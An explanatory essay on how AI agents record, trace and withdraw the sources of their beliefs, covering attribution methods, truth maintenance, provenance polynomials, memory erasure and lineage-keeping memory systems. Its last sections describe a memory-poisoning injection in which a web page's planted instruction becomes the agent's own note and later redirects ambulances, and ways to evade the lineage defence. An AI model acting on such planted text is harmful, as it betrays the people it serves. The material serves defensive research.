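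In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this provenance collapse and give an example from airline customer service. An agent tells a customer that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent bases this claim on its own earlier message, in which it decided that the customer was eligible. It made that decision by combining the customer's health reason with an insurance entry from a booking record, which it had looked up using the customer's ID. When the researchers applied attribution once to the final claim, the booking's cancellation confirmation scored highest, even though it contains no insurance information.

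Tokengeist repeats the attribution at each step, finding up to three earlier messages that most influenced the claim and treating each according to its role.

- A message from the user or the developer counts as an origin, and the trace stops there.
- For a tool's result, the software goes back to the message in which the agent called the tool, and looks for the origin of the details in that call.
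- If the agent wrote the message itself, the software asks what influenced that message, and so on for up to eight steps.

The researchers tested turn-by-turn tracing on 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. The harder part of the test came from TauBench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and shop customers. There, the longest path from a claim to an origin averaged 6.9 steps. With attention or AT2 as the attribution method, a single round of attribution found 18% of the original sources on average, while tracing back turn by turn found 87%. Adding only the fixed link from a tool's result to the call that produced it raised the share by at most four percentage points, so most of the gain came from repeating the attribution.

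Finding a belief's origin is easier than finding the steps that led from it to the belief. On TauBench, the recursive method with attention or AT2 had F1 scores between 40 and 63 out of 100 for the individual links in the chain. These scores are for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two models reported in most detail. F1 penalises both missing and false links, while the 87% figure does not penalise wrongly named sources.

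The reference answers also came from language models. Four GPT models drew the graphs of which message depended on which, and Tang and colleagues checked samples and settled a few disagreements. They say the scores therefore measure agreement with these graphs, not with what happened inside the agent.

In the TauBench tests, the agent was GPT-4.1, whose internal state outsiders can't see, so small open models read the transcript and supplied the attention weights. An auditor can therefore trace an agent built on a closed model, but the result shows how another model connects the messages, not how the agent did. In a separate test, Llama and Qwen traced conversations they had generated themselves. Using attention raised the share of original sources found on TauBench from about 30% to about 90%, although this test covered only claims whose whole path survived when the models regenerated the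 conversations. All the conversations were in English, text-only and built around tool calls, and none involved several agents or a lasting memory.

A trace also covers only the recorded conversation, so it can lead from a decision to a news article that a tool returned, but not from the article to the agency's correspondent. Citations to summaries have the same problem. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a program condense documents before a model answered from them. In one setting, the summaries supported 86% of the model's citations, but the original passages that a second program matched to them supported only 12%. An automatic checker produced both figures, and nobody calibrated it against human judgment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

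### Which component introduced the error?

With a trace, the auditor can look for the first step at which the false claim appears. Wang and colleagues' distinction between derivation and support helps with this. When the second agent has derived its summary from a police bulletin, the summary introduced the error if the bulletin says the bridge is open. If the bulletin also says the bridge is closed, the error was already there. Tang and colleagues report that turn-by-turn tracing made it substantially easier to find where a wrong value had entered a conversation.

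Removing one agent at a time, known as leave-one-out, is less reliable here, for the same reason as with documents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case with three agents in which a fuller calculation gives them credits of 3, 11 and 0. Leave-one-out gives them 0, 8 and 0, so the first agent appears to have contributed nothing. If every agent has an identical copy, removing any one agent changes nothing, because its copy does the same work. Every agent then scores 0, and so does every role when the scores are added up. To see what a role contributed, the auditor would have to remove an agent and its copy together, which requires knowing which agents do the same work.

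### Citations and training data

A model's citations don't always show an auditor which sources it used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes models that produce an answer first and then look for a document to cite, which it calls post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by copying four words of a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of the citations moved to the altered passage, and on a fourth set from the web, 3% did. Three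 models that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from. All four models had 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may cite more faithfully.

If a belief came from the model's training, the auditor has to search the training data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes determining which training data most influenced an output as a fundamental open problem. Its method adjusts the model to make the output slightly more likely and slightly less likely, then measures which training texts the model predicts better or worse. The paper reports that this method outperformed earlier ones on models whose training data are known. The direct check is to retrain the model without the suspected texts, which is slow even in research. *Where's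 the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. An auditor who lacks the training data can use neither method.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services, so an agent that routes ambulances would probably count as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

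Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. This comes close to recording the source of a belief, because it connects a match with the image and database that produced it. For other systems, the article requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, but doesn't explicitly require the log to connect a conclusion with the inputs it rests on. A regulator could interpret appropriate traceability as including such links for an agent that combines many sources. On a narrower reading, a dated list of inputs and outputs might be enough, and the auditor of the flood agent would have only the same plain log.

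The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. An agent with a lasting memory can act on a note it wrote a year ago. If its operator deletes logs after six months, the record of the conversation that produced the note is gone. An auditor can then trace the decision back to the note but no further, unless the agent recorded where the note came from when it wrote it.

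## Can an agent withdraw a belief when its source proves wrong?

Once an auditor finds which source was wrong, the agent needs to remove that source's effect on its beliefs. Its ability to do this depends on what it stored when the source's report arrived.

### Subtracting a bad reading

Suppose three river gauges, each with an error variance of 4, read 10, 10 and 16 cm above a mark on the bridge pier. Precision weighting combines them into an estimate of 12 cm with a variance of 4/3. An engineer then finds that the third gauge is faulty.

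The fused estimate comes from two running totals. The precisions add up to 3/4, and the readings multiplied by their precisions add up to 9. The third gauge contributed 1/4 to the first total and 4 to the second. If the agent kept those two numbers, it can subtract them:

$$\text{height}=\frac{9-4}{\tfrac34-\tfrac14}=10,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{\tfrac34-\tfrac14}=2.$$

This is exactly what the agent would have calculated from the two good gauges. If the agent kept only the fused estimate, it can work out that the three readings added up to 36, but not how much of that came from the faulty gauge. The other two readings average 10 if the faulty gauge read 16, and 15 if it read 6. The agent can still correct the variance, because it knows how precise each gauge was supposed to be, but it can't correct the height.

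The same applies to probabilities. The driver's message at 14:05 doubled the odds that the bridge was closed, from 1.5 to 3. If he later admits he made it up, the agent can halve the odds to 1.5, a probability of 0.60, provided it stored the factor of two under his name.

If the agent keeps the reading itself, it can sometimes get a better estimate by correcting the reading than by subtracting it. Suppose the engineer finds that the third gauge slipped on its post and reads exactly 6 cm too high. The agent can then correct that reading from 16 cm to 10 cm and use all three gauges, which gives 10 cm with a variance of 4/3.

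Subtraction is exact only if the bad reading affected only the totals. Many filters also use their current estimate to decide which new readings to accept. Suppose a fourth, healthy gauge with the same variance reads 7 cm before anyone discovers the fault. The innovation test described earlier rejects any reading that scores above 3.84. With the estimate at 12 cm, the new reading scores 25/(4/3 + 4), or about 4.7, so the filter rejects it. With the correct estimate of 10 cm, it would have scored 9/(2 + 4) = 1.5 and passed.

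Subtracting the faulty gauge now gives 10 cm with a variance of 2, but an agent that had never used that gauge would have 9 cm with a variance of 4/3. The agent can also make the opposite mistake, because a false reading of 16 cm passes the test against 12 cm but fails it against 10 cm. To undo such decisions, the agent has to rerun the filter from the first bad reading, using a log that includes the readings it rejected.

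Even a rerun may not be enough if the agent has already acted on its estimate. It might have sent a drone to inspect the wrong stretch of river, and a rerun cannot supply the pictures the drone would have taken elsewhere.

### Truth maintenance

Many beliefs are sentences rather than numbers, and an agent withdraws them by following its inferences instead of subtracting. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described a way to do this, and Doyle published a fuller account in 1979. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990), a survey of the systems that followed, describes Doyle's invention as an independent module that manages the beliefs of a larger program. The larger program draws the inferences, and the truth maintenance system stores a justification for each inferred belief, which lists the beliefs that the program inferred it from.

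In the flood, the agent might infer in two ways that the bridge is closed. The gauge shows the water at 4.2 metres, and the map puts the road deck at 4 metres. Separately, the camera shows a barrier across the road. The agent then infers from the closure that ambulances should take the northern crossing.

Suppose the camera turns out to have sent a picture from last year's flood. The system first suspends the camera's report and every belief whose current support includes it, in this case the closure and the new route. It then checks whether any suspended belief has another complete justification. The closure still follows from the gauge and the map, so the system restores both the closure and the route. If the gauge later proves faulty too, the system suspends both beliefs again and restores neither.

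The system has to suspend these beliefs before checking them because beliefs can support each other in a circle. For example, one agent may believe that a bridge is closed because of a second agent's summary, which is based on the first agent's note. If the system only checked whether each belief still had an accepted reason, it would keep both the note and the summary after the original report was withdrawn.

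Withdrawing a belief doesn't mean accepting its opposite. An agent that has lost both the camera and the gauge has no opinion on whether the bridge is open. But Doyle's system also allows justifications that depend on the absence of a belief, such as "use the bridge unless there is reason to think it closed". Under that rule, withdrawing the belief that the bridge is closed would automatically send ambulances back over it, so an operator might want someone to look at the bridge first.

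The stored justifications also help when two beliefs conflict. If a driver crosses the bridge safely, the system can trace its belief that the bridge is closed back to the assumptions behind it. The camera must be wrong, and so must either the gauge or the map, but the justifications can't show which.

The system in de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) does this tracing in advance and stores the result. Each belief has a label, which *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems* defines as a set of environments, each a consistent set of assumptions from which the belief follows. The closure's label contains {gauge, map} and {camera}. To see what follows without the camera, the agent ignores every set that includes it. The agent can therefore quickly compare many combinations of trusted sources, but the labels can become very large. If a conclusion needs ten facts and each fact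 has two independent sources, the label contains $2^{10}=1{,}024$ sets, while Doyle's method stores 21 justifications.

Both methods require the program to record the beliefs it actually used. A program that applies explicit rules can do this. A language model can also write down its reasons, but the earlier experiment in which models moved their citations to an altered passage suggests that the stated reasons may not be the ones it used.

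### Provenance polynomials

Databases face the same problem when they combine many tables and one entry proves wrong. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, represent the origin of each result as a polynomial. Every input gets a variable. The database multiplies the variables of inputs that it used together and adds the terms for alternative derivations. If $g$ is the gauge, $m$ the map and $c$ the camera, the closure has the polynomial

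$$g\cdot m+c.$$

To withdraw the camera, the agent sets $c$ to 0. This leaves $g\cdot m$, so the belief stands. If the agent also sets $g$ to 0, the result is 0 and the belief has no support.

The polynomial also shows how copies affect a retraction. Let $w$ be the news-agency story that three newspapers reprinted. If the agent knows where the articles came from, they contribute $3w$ to the polynomial, and setting $w$ to 0 when the agency withdraws its story removes all three. If the agent knows only the newspapers' names, the articles contribute $a_1+a_2+a_3$. When one newspaper prints a correction, the agent then removes only that newspaper's term, and the other two articles still support the closure.

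An agent can use the same polynomial to answer other questions by changing what multiplication and addition mean. To track source authority, it could give each source a level, then define multiplication as taking the lower of two levels and addition as taking the higher. A third party's claim then gains no authority, however many other third parties repeat it.

Probabilities don't fit this scheme directly. Suppose the gauge is right 90% of the time, the map 95% and the camera 80%, and their errors are independent. Putting these figures into the polynomial gives 0.855 + 0.8 = 1.655, which isn't a probability. The agent has to treat the polynomial as a list of alternatives and calculate the chance that at least one holds, which is 1 − 0.145 × 0.2 = 0.971.

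### Must a believer keep its reasons?

All these methods assume that an agent should keep its reasons, but philosophers disagree about whether a rational believer has to. According to foundations theories, a person should hold a belief only while she has a good reason for it. According to coherence theories, she may keep a belief as long as it fits with the rest of what she believes, and should change as little as possible when something conflicts.

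Harman's *Change in View* (1986) illustrates the dispute with a student, Karen. An aptitude test reports that she has a talent for science and music but not for history or philosophy. Her grades only partly agree, since she has done well in history and badly in music. She concludes that the history course must have been easy and that she didn't work hard enough at music. She later learns that the scores were someone else's. A foundations theorist would have her give up the conclusions she drew from the scores. A coherence theorist could let her keep them, because they still fit together and explain her grades.

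Harman argues that people rarely keep track of their reasons, and that remembering them all would clutter the mind. If people had to give up every belief they could no longer justify, they would lose most of what they know. He proposes a weaker rule, that a person should stop believing something if she positively believes that her reasons for it were bad. Under this rule, Karen must give up her conclusions if she remembers that they came from the test, but not if she has forgotten.

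Experiments show that people also keep beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them feedback unrelated to their answers. Even after the researchers explained the deception, participants who had received good feedback rated their ability more highly than those who had received bad feedback. A foundations theorist would call this a mistake, and it also violates Harman's rule if the participants understood that their belief came from the feedback.

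Gärdenfors (1990), in *The Dynamics of Belief Systems*, argues that coherence theories can express the fact that one belief is a reason for another, despite a common objection that they can't. They can do so if the believer ranks her beliefs by how reluctant she would be to give each one up. The ranking determines which beliefs she would give up together, and so which depend on which. But an agent has to store this ranking too. For the agent to stop believing in the closure when it rejects the camera's report, whoever set the ranks must have taken account of that connection.

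Harman's point about clutter matters less for software, which can store a source's name in a few bytes. His weaker rule also causes a problem for an agent that has discarded its sources. If its memory contains only the note "The bridge is closed" and it reads that the news agency has withdrawn its story, the agent cannot tell that the note came from that story. The rule therefore never applies, and the agent keeps the belief.

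Philosophers call a related puzzle the problem of forgotten evidence. Goldman (1999), in *Internalism Exposed*, describes Sally, who believes broccoli is healthy because she read it in a reputable newspaper, but has forgotten where she read it. Most people would say she is still justified in believing it. If she had read it in an unreliable tabloid and forgotten that, many would say she isn't, even though she would now remember the same things.

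Goldman favours the reply that the belief keeps the status it had when Sally formed it, so its history matters even if she can't recall it. Others say that already believing something gives her a reason to go on believing it. Conee and Feldman (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, say that Sally has present evidence after all, because the belief feels like a memory and she knows that her memory is usually reliable. On their view she is justified in both cases but lacks knowledge in the tabloid case.

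An agent with unlabelled notes can act on Conee and Feldman's reply by trusting each note according to how often its notes are right on average. Suppose it has 1,000 notes and expects 95% of them to be right. It then learns that 50 came from an unreliable source and that only half of those are right. If the notes are labelled, the agent can delete those 50 and keep 95% confidence in each of the others. Without labels, it has to lower its confidence in every note to about 93%, which is right on average but slightly too low for the 950 notes from other sources and far too high for the 50 from the unreliable one.

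People in psychology studies don't always make even this adjustment. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) cites work on the sleeper effect, in which a claim from a source with low credibility keeps influencing people after they forget that the source was poor.

### How language models handle retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publicly announces that the paper is unreliable, but language models often don't take this into account. One likely reason is that their training data contain the papers without the notices. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection used to train language models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of the papers in a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the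 retraction. The first check of Gracia's matching method failed, but 145 of 150 new matches then proved correct.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without internet access on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers. They wrongly called a paper retracted in only about 0.1% of their usable answers.

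The models might have been able to identify more retractions than they reported. The prompt asked them to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction. But a user who asks about a paper without mentioning retraction would probably get even less warning. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful studies 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or other concern.

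Models may also associate a retraction with the researcher instead of the paper. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots that used papers by Joachim Boldt, who has had more papers retracted than almost anyone. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of valid papers by other people named J. Boldt.

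Internet access alone doesn't solve the problem. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they requested two overviews of the topic and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for research, didn't get all five right for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools may rely on databases that are slow to pick up retractions. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and 15 papers are too few to rank the tools reliably.

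Models do much better when the correction is part of their input. Gracia gave five models 59 pairs of passages from European Union laws, each with the original text and an official correction. In one pair, the original required firms to keep certain records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. With labels that dated each version and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest chose it 65% of the time.

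The labelled test was easy, since the prompt explained that one passage came from a correction. Gracia also used a single AI model for most of the checking, and co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. Still, the result suggests that an agent should look up a paper's status and give it to the model instead of relying on the model's training. To do that, the agent needs to know which papers it used.

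*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that would reward research agents for making this check:

$$R_a=1-\frac{\text{retracted papers cited without a warning}}{\text{papers cited as support, or 1 if there are none}}.$$

If an agent supports its answer with 20 papers, and two are retracted but not marked as such, it scores 0.9. The score is easy to calculate because retractions are publicly recorded. But it counts only cited papers, so a retracted paper that influenced the answer without being cited doesn't affect it.

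### Erasing a source and everything derived from it

An agent with a lasting memory also has to deal with the notes it wrote from a bad source. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first withdraws every stored item derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining support, much as a truth maintenance system suspends beliefs before restoring them. In systems that didn't follow up on derived items, 69.8% to 94.3% of the invalid memories remained exposed to the agent. With this method, none did, but the experiments assumed a complete record of which items had influenced which.

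*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) addresses a stricter requirement, that anything a user asks an agent to forget should be unreadable even to a thief who later steals all the agent's files and current keys. In the paper's example, Alice tells an assistant her new door code. The assistant writes a summary of the day, a separate note containing the code and, a week later, a profile based on the summary. Deleting Alice's message leaves the code in all three.

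Linera is a system that encrypts each item with its own key. It calculates an original message's key from a master key, and a derived memory's key from the master key and the keys of all the items behind it. To forget the message, Linera changes the master key so that it can no longer produce that message's key but can still produce every key that doesn't depend on it. The keys of the summary, the note and the profile do depend on it, so nobody can calculate them either. All of these items become unreadable at once, including any copies in backups, and the software doesn't have to find them.

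The system still needs a record of what each memory came from. Under Linera's strict rule, everything in the model's context counts as a source, because any of it could have influenced what the model wrote. A looser rule includes only the three items most similar to the new memory. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write the memories, from whole sessions or from four messages at a time. They then deleted the secrets and counted how many an attacker with every file and the current keys could at least partly recover.

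| Method | Secrets recovered, whole sessions | Secrets recovered, four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 | 69 |
| Linera, looser rule | 13 | 0 |
| Linera, strict rule | 0 | 0 |

The strict rule also erases much that is unrelated to the secret. If a memory derives from $f$ messages and the agent forgets a random share $p$ of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about $(1-p)^f$. Memories written from whole sessions and earlier summaries derived from 181.5 messages on average, and forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of these memories. When memories were written from four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8%.

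In a provenance polynomial, multiplication joins sources that were used together, and addition separates alternative justifications. Linera can record only the first. If the flood agent writes "The bridge is closed" with the gauge, the map and the camera all in view, the strict rule stores the equivalent of $g\cdot m\cdot c$. Withdrawing the camera then removes the note, even though the gauge and the map together would have justified it.

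The agent can repair this by having the model write new memories from the surviving messages. Ameur and colleagues tested the agent on questions whose evidence had survived and scored its answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. With whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the messages lowered the score from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the affected memories raised it to 27.9. The rewriting took 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

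Linera's guarantee holds only if the software that records the sources receives the model's whole input, so a tool that reads the memory by another route would break the guarantee. It also fails if an attacker obtained the secret keys before the request, or obtains a copy of the computer's working memory while Linera is carrying out the request. Linera can't recall copies that have already left the system, or hide the record of which item came from which. The tests used models of at most 7 billion parameters. Larger models may copy secrets into their notes more or less often, which would change how much the other methods leak but not the guarantee.

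No storage system can erase what the model learned in training, or what other sources also reveal. If Alice mentioned her door code in two messages, deleting one leaves the code in the other. Indirect evidence can also remain. An agent that has deleted "The user lives in Seattle" may still have notes about the user's ferry to Bainbridge Island and Mariners season ticket, and a model that reads those notes could write the deleted sentence again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that deleting a record doesn't solve this, and that the only remedy regulators have accepted so far is to filter the model's output.

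## How can an agent record origins, and what do the records prove?

An agent can trace a belief to its source, or withdraw it later, only if its software kept a record while the belief was forming. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a standard vocabulary for such records, and the documentation of prov, a software library for writing them, quotes its three main definitions. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a dataset. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

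### A record for one belief

The flood agent's belief that the bridge is closed rests on the camera's view of a barrier and, separately, on the gauge and the map. A minimal record of that belief has four rows.

| Entity | Activity that generated it | Entities the activity used | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 881 from the bridge camera, 14:02 | Capture | None | Road department |
| Caption: "A barrier stands across the road" | Captioning | Frame 881 | Vision model |
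| Belief: the bridge is closed | Inference | Caption, gauge reading, map | Language model |
| Note: "The bridge is closed" | Consolidation | The belief | Language model |

The gauge reading and the map would have their own rows. PROV gives the links standard names, such as "used" between an activity and its inputs and "wasDerivedFrom" between an entity and an earlier one. An auditor can follow the derivation links from the note back to frame 881, an evidence root. If a second note leads to the same frame, she knows that the two notes are not independent.

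The table lists the map as an input but doesn't show whether the model needed it. The model might have reached the same conclusion from the barrier alone. The table also doesn't show that the camera was one reason for the belief and the gauge and map together were another. The agent needs that information to withdraw the camera's report correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore add links for support, contradiction and invalidation. They record only a candidate link when content could have flowed from an input to a claim but nobody has judged whether the input supports the claim. They also propose recording how each link was produced, because a link that software logged during the run deserves more trust than one that a model guessed afterwards.

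Reliability and authority need their own fields. The software could give each entity an authority label like those in AuthMem-Bench, but it can look up the camera's reliability when needed, as long as the record identifies the camera.

### Memory systems that keep lineage

Several memory systems for language-model agents keep links of this kind, though they differ in what they link.

| System | What it stores when writing | What happens when it merges | What it returns |
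|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIR | Verbatim passages, cues such as names and dates, and claims with links to passages | Claims about one person or thing share cues | Claims with their passages |
| Graphiti | The raw input, and facts with the period in which each one held | A repeated fact gains a link to the new input | Facts that lead back to their inputs |
| MHG-Mem | Facts with links to the dialogue and images | Mentions of one object form a group but stay separate | Facts and histories, with the original image on request |

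MEMIR, a memory system by Jin and colleagues, requires every claim to keep a link to a verbatim passage. A search can match a passage, a name or a claim. The software converts each match into the claims linked to it and drops any match that has none. The answering model then receives the claims with their sources, and is instructed to report insufficient evidence if they don't answer the question. A language model writes the claims, and requiring a link doesn't ensure that the passage supports the claim.

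On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about 20 long conversations, MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100 and the next best system scored 40.7. The gap was wider on questions about contradictory statements (32.3 against 20.6) and on questions that the system should decline to answer (37.5 against 25.0). MEMIR also led on most measures in another test, LoCoMo. But on questions that combine several facts, it scored 70.2 from a language-model judge when it ran on GPT-4.1-mini, while the best rival scored 74.8. These tests compared whole systems with different search methods, so they don't show how much the links to passages contributed.

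Graphiti is the open-source engine inside Zep, a commercial memory service. According to *Zep* (2025), the company's own paper, the engine updates its facts without losing earlier information. It stores each input as an "episode", which Zep describes as a raw record of everything that enters the system, and links facts to these episodes. Zep (2026) says it keeps the links because a fact written by a language model matches no source word for word, so nobody could find its source by searching for the text.

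According to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, when a user deletes an episode, Graphiti removes a fact only if no other episode is linked to it. In a provenance polynomial, this corresponds to adding the sources together, which treats each as sufficient by itself. This suits a fact that two people stated separately. But a fact that needed both the gauge and the map would remain after either was deleted. Copied articles also count as separate episodes, so deleting one leaves the fact in place.

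Zep also says that developers can trace a response to the facts the agent retrieved, and from there to the original data. Tracing a response to retrieved facts shows what the model received, but not which of those facts it used, which is what attribution methods try to determine. On the project's page, the company also calls Zep the "State of the Art in Agent Memory", but the comparison by Jin and colleagues doesn't support this. With GPT-4.1-mini on LoCoMo, Zep's scores from the judge were 66.9 on questions about a single fact and 60.2 on questions about time, compared with 87.4 and 80.7 for a system called SimpleMem. However, Jin and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and Zep may have improved since.

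An agent that sees images has a further problem, because a caption may omit a detail needed to answer a later question. *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that sees several backpacks on different web pages and must later describe the main zipper of the one purchased. The agent may also have to say whether an earlier offer for the same backpack was cheaper and in stock. The paper's system, MHG-Mem, uses a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of items.

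When MHG-Mem stores a conversation, a vision-language model extracts facts, and the software attaches the date and image identifiers to them. The model also decides whether each newly mentioned object is already in the memory. If so, the software adds the mention to that object's group without overwriting earlier mentions. A language model then writes a history of each attribute that changed, such as a price, and the software links every value in the history to the fact it came from. To answer a question, a model searches the facts, groups and histories, and can open the original image.

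The researchers also measured how much the links improve scores. With Qwen3.8-27B, the complete MHG-Mem system averaged 73.3 out of 100 on three tests. It scored 71.7 without the links between histories and supporting facts, and 69.8 when it had the links but couldn't open the original dialogue and images. Grouping the mentions of one object added 4.8 points, more than either of these. The best rival scored 63.3, so most of MHG-Mem's lead came from better organisation rather than from provenance. A designer who keeps lineage mainly to get more accurate answers can therefore expect a modest gain, which depends on keeping the original data as well as the links.

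### Signed notes and suspect ancestors

An attacker can alter a link to a source, and even an intact link doesn't stop the agent from acting on what the source says. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) describe a memory that addresses both problems. The attack they consider hardest begins with an ordinary web page. In the flood, the page might say that the road department wants all ambulances at the northern crossing. The agent reads it and writes a summary in its own name. Weeks later it retrieves the summary, which looks like its own note, and sends the ambulances.

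MemLineage deals with this in five steps.

1. When the agent writes a note, the software records the writer, the time, and the earlier items that the note may derive from. It signs this record with the writer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which becomes invalid if a single character of the record changes.
2. The software adds a short digital fingerprint of the note to an append-only log. The log combines all the fingerprints into one value, so nobody can alter or remove an old entry without changing that value. Deleting a note adds a deletion marker and leaves the original fingerprint in place.
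3. Every item that the model could see when it wrote the note becomes a possible parent. An attribution method gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the note.
4. The note inherits the worst trust level among its influential parents. Levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external material such as web pages.
5. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate checks the notes behind it. If one of them descends from an untrusted source, the gate can refuse, ask the user, or remove the suspect text and let the model try again.

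If $w(p,c)$ is the weight of parent $p$ for note $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold for counting as influential, the rule in the fourth step is

$$t(c)=\max_{p\,:\,w(p,c)>\tau} t(p),$$

and $t(c)$ is 0 if no parent exceeds the threshold. It follows that an external page's label reaches every later note in a chain, provided that every weight along the chain exceeds $\tau$. At each step the untrusted parent is one of those over which the rule takes the maximum, so the new note can't get a better level.

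The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the weights. Ouyang and Hou work through a case in which a language model judges influence and its confidence falls with every rewriting, giving weights of 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22 for the first five steps. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. Because the fifth note then has no influential parent, the software marks it as trusted. Raising the threshold makes the label disappear sooner, although it might seem stricter. Small errors also add up over a chain. If a judge recognised 95% of derivations, independently at each step, it would catch all five steps only 77% of the time.

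An attacker can exploit this by getting the agent to write a note without recording the page as a parent, or by surrounding the page with trusted material to lower its weight. In one of the paper's cases, an external parent with a weight of 0.20 fell below the threshold of 0.3, and the sensitive action went ahead. The operator can prevent the first attack by refusing sensitive actions that rest on notes without parents, but this also blocks a reminder that the user dictated, which has no parent either.

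The main test ran three scripted attacks against each of three designs. With no defence, all three attacks succeeded. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer planted the note, because in the other two the agent had signed the harmful note itself. MemLineage stopped all three. The script gave every parent a weight of 1, so the result confirms that the rule works when every derivation is detected, but not that a judge would detect them all.

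Tests with live models were small. In one workflow, an agent summarised an outside document and recalled the summary in a later session. GPT-5.3-Codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, but with so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never took the action, even without a defence.

### When everything becomes untrusted

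MemLineage extends information-flow control, a technique security researchers have studied since the 1970s. Every piece of data gets an integrity label that shows how far the system trusts its origin. Anything calculated from several pieces gets the lowest of their labels, which is the rule above with every weight set to 1. A policy then keeps low-integrity data away from sensitive operations. Ouyang and Hou describe Fides, a system that applies these labels, along with labels for confidential data, to the tools an agent calls. Fides blocks any call that would break the policy, but it discards its labels at the end of each run, so a note saved in one session returns in the next without them.

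Giving every parent full weight removes the need for a judge and catches every derivation from the recorded context, but it also makes labels spread very fast. Suppose 2% of the items an agent reads are untrusted, and it writes each note with 50 randomly chosen items in view. A note stays trusted only if all 50 items are trusted, which has a probability of $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. If the agent then condenses ten such notes, each written from different items, into a profile, the chance that the profile stays trusted is less than 1 in 20,000. Soon nearly everything in the memory is untrusted, and an operator who wants the agent to do anything useful has to switch the policy off or approve every action by hand.

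Labelling individual values instead of the whole context avoids some of this. In one of the paper's cases, an agent is paying a bill with an untrusted note also in view. A rule for the whole context must refuse the payment. A narrower rule allows it if both the recipient and the amount came from the trusted bill. If an attacker's text supplied the recipient, the software can replace it with the one on the bill. Across 13 legitimate actions in such mixed contexts, the rule for the whole context allowed none, while the narrower rule allowed nine to be completed and blocked every value the attacker had supplied. In these tests, however, the researchers told the software which values had a trusted source. A working product would have to get that information from the bank or the address book.

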